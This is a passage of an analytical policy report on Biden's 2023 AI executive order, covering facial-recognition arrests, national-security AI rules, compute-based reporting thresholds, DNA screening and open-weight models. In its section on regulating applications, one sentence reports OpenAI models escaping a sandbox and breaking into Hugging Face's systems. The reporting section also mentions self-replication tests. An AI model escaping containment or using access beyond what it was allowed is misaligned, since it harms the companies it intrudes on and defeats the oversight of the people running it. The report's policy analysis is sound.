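There are good reasons for national security programs to have different procedures. OMB's guidance relied partly on consulting affected communities and publishing lists of AI systems, which is difficult for a program whose existence is secret. The administration also had precedents, since Congress had exempted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from parts of the Advancing American AI Act in 2022, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had its own exception for national security.

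But the reasons do not explain why agencies needed no new safeguards in the meantime. Agencies can test a system for errors, or check whether it wrongly flags Muslims more often than other travelers, without publishing anything. Biden could have required these steps in interim rules while his staff wrote the memorandum.

### The evidence from false arrests

The objections to facial recognition arose from several arrests of innocent people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home in front of his wife and daughters. They suspected him of stealing watches because software had matched a poor-quality image from a store's security video to his old driver's license photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In New Jersey,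 Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a false match. By the time Biden signed the order, journalists had reported six such cases in the United States, all involving Black people.

The six cases show that facial recognition has led to false arrests, but they cannot show how often, since police rarely disclose when they have used it. The racial pattern in these cases is consistent with NIST tests published in 2019, in which many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

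It is less clear whether these cases support a ban or better procedures. In both Detroit cases, detectives had also shown a witness a photo lineup, and the witness picked the wrong person. Police might have avoided the arrests by requiring independent evidence before acting on a match. Detroit agreed to such a rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit the ACLU had brought for Williams. Toomey was skeptical of human review as a safeguard, because people tend to trust a machine's result and discount evidence against it. He also argued that perfect accuracy would not solve every problem. Janus, a program run by an intelligence research agency, aimed to recognize faces in huge video collections, including from more than half a mile away. A system like this that worked perfectly would be better at tracking people who had done nothing wrong.

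### What Biden could have ordered

Biden could have limited federal police directly, as he did in his 2022 policing order, which restricted chokeholds and unannounced "no-knock" entries by federal officers. He could have told the FBI and the immigration agencies not to arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone, or to stop using predictive policing where no statute required it. Section 7.1 therefore reflects a choice as well as the limits of his power.

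Biden could not have given Detroit's police the same order, because the Constitution bars the federal government from commanding state and local officers to carry out federal policy. Even the strictest rules for federal agencies would therefore not have protected Williams or Woodruff directly.

The president had indirect ways to influence state and local police. The FBI lets many of these forces search its photographs, and Biden could have set conditions on those searches. He could also have tried to attach conditions to federal police grants, as the order did with life-science research grants. Grant conditions would have been legally riskier, because a president generally needs authority from Congress to add them, and several courts had blocked the first Trump administration from withholding police grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration agents. But the order did not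 even direct the attorney general to find out which conditions the law allowed.

### Data bought from brokers

The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police normally need a warrant to get a record of someone's movements from a phone company. Federal agencies have bought similar records without a warrant from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. AI makes these purchases more useful because it can search and combine far more records than an analyst could. Fight for the Future said that many of the AI tools sold to police depended on data bought this way.

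Section 9 required OMB to identify the personal data that agencies buy, including the location of people's devices, and to evaluate agencies' standards for handling it. But it did not require a warrant or prohibit any purchase, and it excluded data used "for the purposes of national security" from both tasks. The review could therefore have missed some of the purchases that most worried civil-liberties groups.

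The ACLU listed government purchases of data from brokers among the "critical work" still to be done. It also criticized agencies for poorly assessing how their own practices affect privacy. The order did slightly more about those assessments than the ACLU's statement suggests, since it gave OMB 180 days to ask the public how to improve them. The ACLU was right about the purchases. Biden could have told agencies to stop buying location data without a warrant, and he didn't need Congress to do it.

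### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden issued the promised memorandum, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order. Much of it was about speeding up the adoption of AI, but it also called for detailed rules, which appeared in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

The framework banned some uses outright, which partly answered Venzke's question about whether AI should be used at all. The exact wording of the bans mattered a great deal:

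| Banned use | What the wording still allowed |
|---|---|
| Tracking people for exercising constitutional rights | Tracking them partly for another reason, because the ban covered only tracking based "solely" on those rights |
| Working out a person's race, religion or politics from biometric data | Combining biometric data with other information |
| Detecting a person's emotional state | Doing so for "a lawful and justified reason" |
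| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | Using AI to inform an official's decision |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Doing so with rigorous testing and trained human oversight |
| Removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | No exception |

The framework classified other uses as "high-impact" and required safeguards for them. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, and determining immigration status. The framework also covered the uses on OMB's list if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration. The safeguards resembled those in OMB's guidance and included training operators not to rely too heavily on a system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year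 at a time if they would seriously impede critical operations.

The framework directed agencies to notify federal employees, service members and people with a job offer when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to give them a way to dispute it where practicable. It gave no such right to anyone else, including travelers whom software had labeled a threat.

In a second Just Security collection, Patel credited the administration with tackling a subject that the European Union's AI law had avoided. But she thought most of the bans were very narrow, because an agency can usually point to some reason besides a person's speech for targeting them. She was more positive about the safeguards for high-impact uses. Her main complaint was that nearly all the work would happen "behind closed doors", with agencies' own privacy and civil-liberties offices in charge of oversight. She wrote that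 such offices at DHS had repeatedly failed to stop racial and religious profiling. The public still could not tell whether a given program came under the framework or OMB's guidance, an uncertainty she had pointed out a year earlier.

Others made similar points about oversight. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had worked in Biden's White House, noted that agencies would report to the president and the national security adviser but were not required to report to Congress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, said it would be a problem if intelligence agencies oversaw their own waivers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, was somewhat more hopeful. Asked whether the memorandum meaningfully restricted the agencies, he answered "kind of, maybe", but he found the framework encouraging and thought both documents went well beyond what the law required.

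The ACLU was harsher, saying that the agencies would be able to "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. That is a fair criticism of the oversight, but the framework also gave the ACLU some of what it had asked for by including written safeguards for immigration and watchlisting systems.

### The Justice Department's report and the change of president

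The Justice Department published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, in December 2024, covering identification and surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing, and the risk scores that courts and prisons use. It recommended practices such as testing tools before use, training staff and keeping people responsible for decisions, but police forces could ignore these recommendations, as section 7.1 had implied. Trump revoked the order about seven weeks later, which ended its instruction to follow up with proposals for legislation. This outcome was consistent with Fight for the Future's prediction that reports alone would not restrain police.

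Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel NSM-25, although Patel had warned that a new administration might not keep it. Agencies had 180 days to begin applying the framework's safeguards, so the deadline fell in April 2025, three months into Trump's term.

On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It accuses previous administrations of "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to adopt AI faster. It also bars them from using AI to censor speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Like some of Biden's bans, which covered only what was done "unlawfully", the surveillance ban adds little to what the law already forbids.

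In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that the replacement memorandum had no framework of banned and high-impact uses. EPIC was also troubled by its reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The wording matters most in immigration, where Biden's framework had expressly covered systems affecting people seeking to enter the country.

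Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read NSPM-11 and an executive order from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" toward advanced AI. This is compatible with EPIC's criticism, because although the memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and orders new testing methods, an agency could still use a well-tested, controllable system to watch the wrong people.

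Trump also told officials to write a new policy for AI in national-security systems within 90 days, by early September 2026. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate, which resembles what Toomey proposed in 2023, but those rules are now set by OMB's 2025 memorandum. The ACLU pointed out that the memorandum no longer requires agencies to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them.

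## Reports on the largest AI models: what AI safety advocates welcomed and what they found missing

Biden put off most decisions about AI in policing and intelligence, but he gave the Commerce Department only 90 days to start collecting reports from the companies building the largest AI models. AI safety advocates considered this reporting requirement, in section 4.2, the most important part of the order. They also saw it as limited, because a company could report a dangerous model and still release it.

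### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 applied to any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The Federal Register text lists what the company had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis":

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
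- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. AI safety advocates have long feared that people could not shut down a model that had copied itself to other computers.

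Section 4.2 does not mention release, but press accounts often treated a model's release as the deadline for reporting. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) said companies had to share test results before releasing a model, and Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* had described the duty in much the same way. Because companies had to report their plans, officials would normally hear about a large model well before the public did, but the section set no waiting period.

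Whether a model counts as a dual-use foundation model depends on how dangerous it is, which is hard to judge before anyone has built it. The order therefore used a numerical test until Commerce could write a better one. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

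Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models. The order covered clusters in a single data center that had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

This test settled a question that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called in the Senate for AI regulation, raised on the morning of 30 October in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*. Working only from the fact sheet, he asked who would decide which models posed a serious risk, and predicted that companies would argue that theirs did not. That argument would not have helped them above the threshold. Marcus also included an objection from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, that many AI systems, including most driverless cars, did not rely much on foundation models. She was right that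 the order's reports would miss them, since such systems need far less computing power.

### How much computing the threshold meant

The most advanced AI chip in wide use in 2023, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic estimate might assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. The sum is then:

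- 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million ÷ 50,000 chips = about 1,390 hours, or 58 days.

If a company rented the chips for $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $140 million.

Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Playground AI and an opponent of the rule, posted a much larger figure, saying that reporting began at 414 million H100 hours. The calculation gives that result if the chips use 32-bit numbers, which limits an H100 to about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second, and run at full speed throughout. Assuming the slower format makes the answer about 15 times larger, while assuming perfect efficiency makes it 2.5 times smaller. The result is about six times the hours a normal training run would need to reach the threshold, so if anything the mistake made the rule look milder than it was.

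The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second was similarly ambiguous because the order did not specify which of a chip's speeds to use. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. But an H100 is nominally twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and twice as fast again if it can skip zeros (sparsity). Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing and AI policy whom Mowshowitz quoted, put the threshold at about 50,000 H100s, or 25,000 "if you assume sparse operations". The threshold was high on any of these counts, and Heim knew of no public information about a cluster of 50,000 H100s. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

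The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. By the same arithmetic, a developer could reach it with 1,000 chips in less than three days, for about $140,000. The reporting requirement would therefore cover start-ups and university laboratories as well as the largest companies.

Henshall (2023) reports in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that no model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The research organization Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of that computing power. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, attended a briefing on the order. He told Henshall that an official said the administration had chosen a threshold that would exclude current models but probably cover the next generation. Epoch found that the computing power used in training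 was doubling every six months, and at that pace a fivefold increase takes about 14 months.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Developers can rent chips from cloud-computing companies, so Section 4.2 required Commerce to propose a rule on those companies' foreign customers within 90 days. American cloud companies would have to report any foreigner who used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold for such a model was the same 10^26 operations. Cloud companies would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that refused to report such customers.

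A second proposed rule, due within 180 days, would make those resellers check the identity of every foreign account holder and record their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering. The Center for AI Safety mentioned a proposal to extend the resellers' checks to domestic customers. Commerce proposed its cloud rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

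Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thought this part of the order was too weak. He objected in the DC Journal that officials would learn about risky sales but have no way to block them. He gave the example of Falcon 180B, a powerful language model that the United Arab Emirates had trained on computers rented from Amazon, and warned that China or Iran could do the same.

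His example also reveals a gap he did not mention, which is that Amazon would not have had to report Falcon 180B because the model's estimated training computation was less than 4% of the threshold. Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations.

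### Synthetic DNA

Section 4.4 dealt with the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone orders the DNA of a dangerous pathogen from a commercial laboratory. Only some laboratories checked their orders for such sequences.

Biden's remedy was to require recipients of federal research grants to buy from suppliers that followed a screening framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to write the framework, which would identify dangerous sequences, standardize checks on orders and buyers, and explain how to report suspicious activity. Funding agencies then had another 180 days to put the requirement into effect. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but they would lose their federally funded customers.

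AI safety advocates had few objections to the order's DNA measures. Mowshowitz called them "the closest thing to a restriction" in the order and thought they were clearly good. Green-Lowe thought biosecurity was the one area where the administration had used its power properly, because federal money is so common in biotechnology that few large companies would risk losing it. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* also highlighted the funding condition.

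Katie Link, who worked on healthcare AI at Hugging Face, supported stronger DNA screening for a different reason. She argued that much of the know-how for making a biological weapon was already online, and that the hardest part was the laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and unpredictable. If she was right, controlling materials would do more good than controlling the information models can provide. She doubted that the order's measures on open models would help much, and worried about their effect on biological research.

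The main weakness of the DNA provision was that a buyer with no federal grant could still order from a supplier that did no screening. The White House published the screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace it.

### Why safety advocates welcomed the reports

The Center for AI Safety gave measured approval in its newsletter. It said the reports would give the White House "visibility" into how companies developed AI and managed its risks, and that the order showed "a clear commitment to address growing AI risks". But it described the government as still gathering information.

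Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, said to Henshall that a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that these might be dangerous. She called this "kind of crazy" and thought it reasonable for the government to respond that it needed to know more. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told Scientific American that the order was a "big lead-in to regulation because it's collecting a lot of data".

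Mowshowitz considered the reporting duty "the biggest game in the whole document" and the thresholds well chosen. He thought a lower threshold would have met more resistance and a higher one would have had too little effect, though he accepted a real risk that 10^26 was too high. He thought the definition of a dual-use foundation model was mostly excellent, but he would have dropped the firm minimum of tens of billions of parameters because a smaller model might become dangerous. He liked the order's general definition of AI much less, because he thought it might cover an automated toilet flusher but miss a system that set its own objectives. He also disliked Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

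Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was "pleasantly surprised" that the administration had kept a computing threshold. He disagreed with the many critics who thought governments should regulate only the uses of AI, arguing that nobody can reliably predict what a more powerful general-purpose model will be able to do, so regulators cannot list its dangerous uses in advance. He considered a threshold the light-touch approach because it limits special oversight to the few developers that need it.

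According to Mowshowitz's *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett thought from the fact sheet that the order largely missed the issues that mattered, but the threshold led him to reconsider after he read the full text. A reader who commented on the same post suggested that the order's vocabulary might matter more than its requirements, because it is easier to pass a fire-safety rule for restaurants if the law already has a concept of a restaurant. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models, SB 53, is some evidence for this, since it also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

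The Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in Oxford, and Yoshua Bengio do not appear to have issued statements on the order when it came out. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had become one of the best-known people warning about catastrophic risk. Jonas Schuett of GovAI posted a summary of the fact sheet, and Toner posted a favorable thread, but these were individual comments.

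### What the government could do with a report

The order did not explain what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Toner told Henshall that this was "totally unclear". Tim Fist of CNAS had raised the same doubt on the day of the signing, in CNAS (2023), though he expected the reporting requirement to push companies in a safer direction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo sounded more confident, telling CNBC that companies would have to describe their precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", and that her department planned to hold them accountable.

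Hammond expected the government to intervene, and believed it could prevent a release or even order a company to delete a model. Presidents had recently used the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things against their will, and he thought they could also use it to stop production. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Army and Air Force, called even compulsory disclosure under the Act "very aggressive" and said action against an unsafe model "would be a stretch". He did not expect companies to sue over disclosure, because nearly all of those affected were already working with the government.

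Blanchard's view is more convincing, at least for the powers that Commerce used. The relevant part of the Act lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. These powers go beyond what section 4.2 called for, but they are all for obtaining information. A person who willfully refuses to supply it risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but a company that truthfully reported a dangerous model would not have broken any rule.

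Some experts also doubted whether officials could understand the reports they received. Paul Barrett of New York University told the Washington Examiner that without new money from Congress, the government might lack the resources to assess companies' training and testing (*Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles*). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, noted in Scientific American that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for the government.

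The order did point toward stronger controls. Section 4.4 gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The secretary's report to the president had to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models, including safety requirements. Mowshowitz saw the whole order as groundwork for later action, but he acknowledged a fear that people might mistake it for real action and lose interest in doing more.

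### No duty to test and no minimum standard

Green-Lowe thought it odd that companies had to report the results of red-teaming but did not have to do any. Until NIST finished its guidance, the order required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had done none had no results to report. NIST published drafts of guidance on managing the misuse of dangerous models in July 2024 and January 2025, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

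A duty to report test results could discourage testing, since a company that does not look for a danger has nothing to disclose. Mowshowitz shared this worry but thought the opposite effect was likely to be strong, because a developer with no results to report would stand out. This is plausible for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had publicly promised to test their models, but less so for a newcomer that had made no such promise.

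The order also did not set a minimum standard of safety. Green-Lowe pointed out that companies had to describe their precautions but could decide for themselves whether those were adequate. The Center for AI Safety also noted that companies would not have to adopt "sufficient or effective safety practices". It wanted binding commitments that would prevent the release of unsafe systems. It added that even ideal testing would not address some dangers, since armed forces might build dangerous systems on purpose and competition might lead people to hand important decisions to machines.

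Some of those who praised the order on 30 October assumed that it required companies to test their models before release. Scharre wrote in the CNAS collection that the order's measures would ensure that companies' most powerful systems "are rigorously tested to ensure they are safe before public deployment". In its *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023), Accountable Tech, which campaigns against harmful practices by technology companies, applauded "premarket testing requirements". Section 4.2 contains no such requirement, although the fact sheet suggested that the order did.

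Marcus read the same fact sheet more skeptically. He suspected that a company could still release a clearly dangerous product as long as it told the government about the risks, and the full text of the order confirmed this. He compared this with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves a drug only if there is evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks. Marcus wanted independent scientists to review AI models in a similar way, and wrote that the order was "a long long way" from that.

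### Measured against a licensing system

Five days before the signing, two organizations had set out what a much stronger system would look like. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) is a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI. It supported a licensing system similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The order differed from it on nearly every point:

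| What the letter called for | What the order provided |
|---|---|
| Federal licenses, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models | Reports on models above a computing threshold |
| Independent evaluation of harms, from discrimination to loss of control | Companies' own test results, with NIST guidance on testing |
| No deployment unless the developer shows that a system is safe and its benefits outweigh its risks | No approval needed |
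| A federal oversight body for AI | Reports to Commerce, and an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure |
| Work toward binding international agreements | Work with other countries on shared frameworks and standards |

Blumenthal wrote that the order was "mirroring our bipartisan framework", in a post that the White House included among its endorsements. This overstated the similarity, since the order created neither a licensing system nor a new regulator to run one.

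It would be unfair to blame Biden for most of these differences. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had addressed their letter to eight members of Congress because only Congress could create such a system. Fist made the same point about the order, writing that anyone who wanted "more toothy regulation" would probably have to wait for legislation. The lack of a duty to test is a fairer criticism, because Biden could at least have tried to make companies answer specific questions about their models' abilities, which would have required them to test the models.

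Licensing also had a practical problem. The letter said developers should have to demonstrate that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable", but in 2023 nobody had tests that could establish this. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not even know how to define which models were dangerous enough to need reporting. A licensing office would therefore have had little basis for its decisions. This is a good reason to start by collecting information, but not to do only that.

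Mowshowitz noticed that the order did not mention liability either, a developer's legal responsibility to pay for harm its model causes. In a position paper on 24 October, Bengio and other researchers had called on governments to hold developers legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and to be ready to license exceptionally capable models. Like licensing, a new federal right to sue would have needed an act of Congress.

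The Future of Life Institute was still asking for binding rules in June 2026, when Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, called that order "an important step in the right direction" but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough. By contrast, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, wrote in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* that a Trump order "wisely stops short" of mandatory licensing.

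### The 2024 reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before Commerce's first deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau then drafted a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or expected to acquire a large cluster, within the next six months. The bureau would send questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

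The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about eight weeks' work for one person at each of 15 companies. It also wrote that the model threshold was still higher than the amount of computing used for "all or virtually all models in use".

Under the proposal, clusters would need faster internal connections than before to have to be reported, but they would no longer need to be in a single data center. A company therefore could not avoid reporting by spreading its chips across several buildings. The bureau also excluded sparsity from the calculation, which removed one of the ambiguities in Heim's estimates. It left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

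The bureau's legal reasoning focused less on catastrophe than AI safety advocates might have expected. To fit the Defense Production Act's focus on national defense, the bureau argued that makers of military equipment would need dual-use foundation models, so the government had to know whether enough companies were developing them and whether the models were reliable and secure. One stated purpose was to decide whether officials should "stimulate development". The bureau discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication only at the end. This caution fits the advice of Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, who had told the Washington Examiner that the White House would have to be "very careful" about how it used the Act.

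Marcus had also asked whether companies' test results would become public. Under the proposal they would not have, because the Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. Marcus wanted independent scientists to check the companies' tests, but without published results they would have had no chance to do so.

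The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, the revocation halted the rulemaking and the requirement to submit test results. The answers to the January 2024 survey remain confidential.

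## The computing threshold and openly released models: objections from researchers, start-ups and investors

Commerce never finished its permanent reporting rule, so the researchers, founders and investors who criticized the computing threshold in 2023 were mostly arguing about effects it might have later. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online-education company Coursera, conceded that the order "isn't currently stifling startups and open source" but thought it was a step in that direction. Three years later, some of the critics' claims seem to have held up much better than others.

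### Cheaper computing and a fixed line

The order's general threshold was a fixed number, but computing gets cheaper every year. Ng and Jim Fan, a research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, both warned that today's supercomputer would be tomorrow's pocket watch. Ng concluded that more and more developers, including small companies, would run into the threshold. Suhail Doshi expected that an iPhone would one day match all the AI chips in Microsoft's cloud, and the rule would then seem "comical to our children". Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said he didn't know the right way to regulate AI, but he thought this approach would lead to the government regulating private individuals' computing "at an exponential rate".

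They were right that the cost of reaching the threshold would fall, but the fall would take years. Epoch had estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, the cost would fall from about $140 million in 2023 to $14 million in about 2032 and $1 million in about 2041. Doshi's phone would take longer. The fastest iPhone of 2023 could perform about 35 trillion simple operations a second, so it would have needed some 90,000 years to reach the threshold. Phones would have to improve at the same rate for about 40 years before one could reach it in a year.

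A start-up can raise $14 million, so Ng's prediction was reasonable for the 2030s if the Commerce Department kept the computing threshold unchanged. But the order told the department to replace that threshold with its own conditions and update them regularly, so officials could have raised the threshold as computing got cheaper.

Mowshowitz thought the threshold might have to come down instead. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so 10^26 operations would produce a more capable model each year, and perhaps a more dangerous one. The trend Ng described is also real, but it is a reason to raise the threshold.

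### The cost of complying

Ng also argued that small companies lack the compliance staff of big technology firms, so the same paperwork would hurt them more. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities*, similarly predicted that AI would become "much more difficult for smaller players to navigate". But Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, called the order "a mixed bag for startups" in *What’s in the AI executive order*, since the order also set up a pilot program for AI research resources and eased immigration for people with AI skills.

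Reporting cost little compared with the training runs that triggered it, although fixed costs weigh more on small firms. Commerce estimated in 2024 that the reports would take each company about eight weeks of one person's time a year. At $150 an hour, that is about $50,000, or less than 0.05% of the price of a $140 million training run. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone could point to a hard part of the reports. He thought a company unable to assemble the information could not be trusted with the other precautions a model of that size needs.

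The argument is much stronger for biological models, where a developer could reach the lower threshold for about $140,000. If reporting took a similar amount of work, it would add more than a third to that cost. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold.

### Applications or models

Doshi wrote, "Regulate applications, not technology." Ng and Fan agreed that rules belonged at the "application layer", meaning the products people build with a model. On this view, a model is like an electric motor, and the government should regulate the medical device or car that contains it. Fan thought AI products in healthcare and driving should meet stringent requirements and perhaps pass audits, but that burdening the underlying models would slow progress unnecessarily.

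Fan argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. In his example, someone downloads an ordinary object detector, trains a classifier to guess people's ethnicity, and mounts a gun on a robot dog. The threshold would miss this machine, because its software would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of the computing used for a large language model. The example shows that a small model can be deadly, which is a reason to have rules on weapons as well, but it doesn't show that large models are safe to ignore.

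Mowshowitz replied that a sufficiently capable general model has no particular application to regulate, because the same system can write a cover letter or a computer virus, depending on what the user types. He argued that once a developer has published the weights, someone will try whatever the model can be modified to do, and a law against certain uses will not stop them. He also thought that regulating uses would require more surveillance, because someone would have to check every command to every general model, while a rule based on training computation would require monitoring only a few large clusters. He pointed out that most of the order, apart from Section 4.2, already dealt with particular applications and harms.

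Rules on applications can work well when an identifiable business, such as a hospital, carmaker or landlord, stands between the model and the harm, because that business can be sued. The amount of computing behind its software then hardly matters. These rules are less useful against a person who downloads a model to attack a power company, since the law can usually only punish the attack afterwards. Some harms may involve no application at all. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

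So Mowshowitz's argument was stronger for the most capable models, and Ng and Fan's was stronger for most of the AI that people encounter in daily life. But Mowshowitz argued for a stricter rule than section 4.2, which did not stop a company from publishing the weights of a model it had reported.

### What section 4.6 asked for

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with the open release of dual-use foundation models, which it described as models with "widely available model weights". According to its opening, publishing weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards.

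It then gave the secretary of commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics, civil society and others, and to send the president a report with recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks and benefits of such models, including what happens when people fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing the risks.

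Section 4.6 did not restrict the release of model weights or require permission for it. Section 4.2 was an awkward fit for open developers because it required companies above the computing threshold to explain how they protected their weights from theft. A company planning to publish its weights would have had little to report, which the order did not forbid.

Defenders of open models worried that the recommendations could lead to regulation, because the consultation named it as an option and the order did not say what evidence would justify it.

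### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

On 3 November 2023, four days after the signing, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden an open letter on the subject. Its signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and John Carmack, a programmer known for the video game *Doom*. The Press Herald also named Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral. The firm had a financial interest in the outcome, since it had invested in Replit and would lead an investment in Mistral the following month.

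Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told the newspaper that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "do not speak for the vast majority" of people who had contributed to the industry. He said most engineers and founders had stayed out of the debate until they saw from the order that regulation might come sooner than they expected. A few months later, Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were obviously regulatory capture.

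The letter's signatories asked Biden not to restrict open-source AI. In *Open Source AI*, the engineer McNamara (2023) summarized their argument that openness supports innovation and collaboration. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, pointed readers to the letter in *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He called the order "a premature and pessimistic political solution to unknown technical problems".

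Their most specific complaint was that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and would subject small companies to oversight designed for the largest ones. Part of the definition supports this, because it covers any model that someone could "easily" modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how other people modify it, so a start-up could not be sure that its model fell outside the definition.

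But the definition also required at least tens of billions of parameters. Mistral's only public model at the time had about 7 billion, and Replit's latest coding model had about 3 billion. Mistral did release a model with 47 billion parameters that December, so Mensch's concern was not idle. Even then the company would have had nothing to report, because the duty still depended on the computing threshold. The open models of the period were nowhere near it:

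| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Approximate training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
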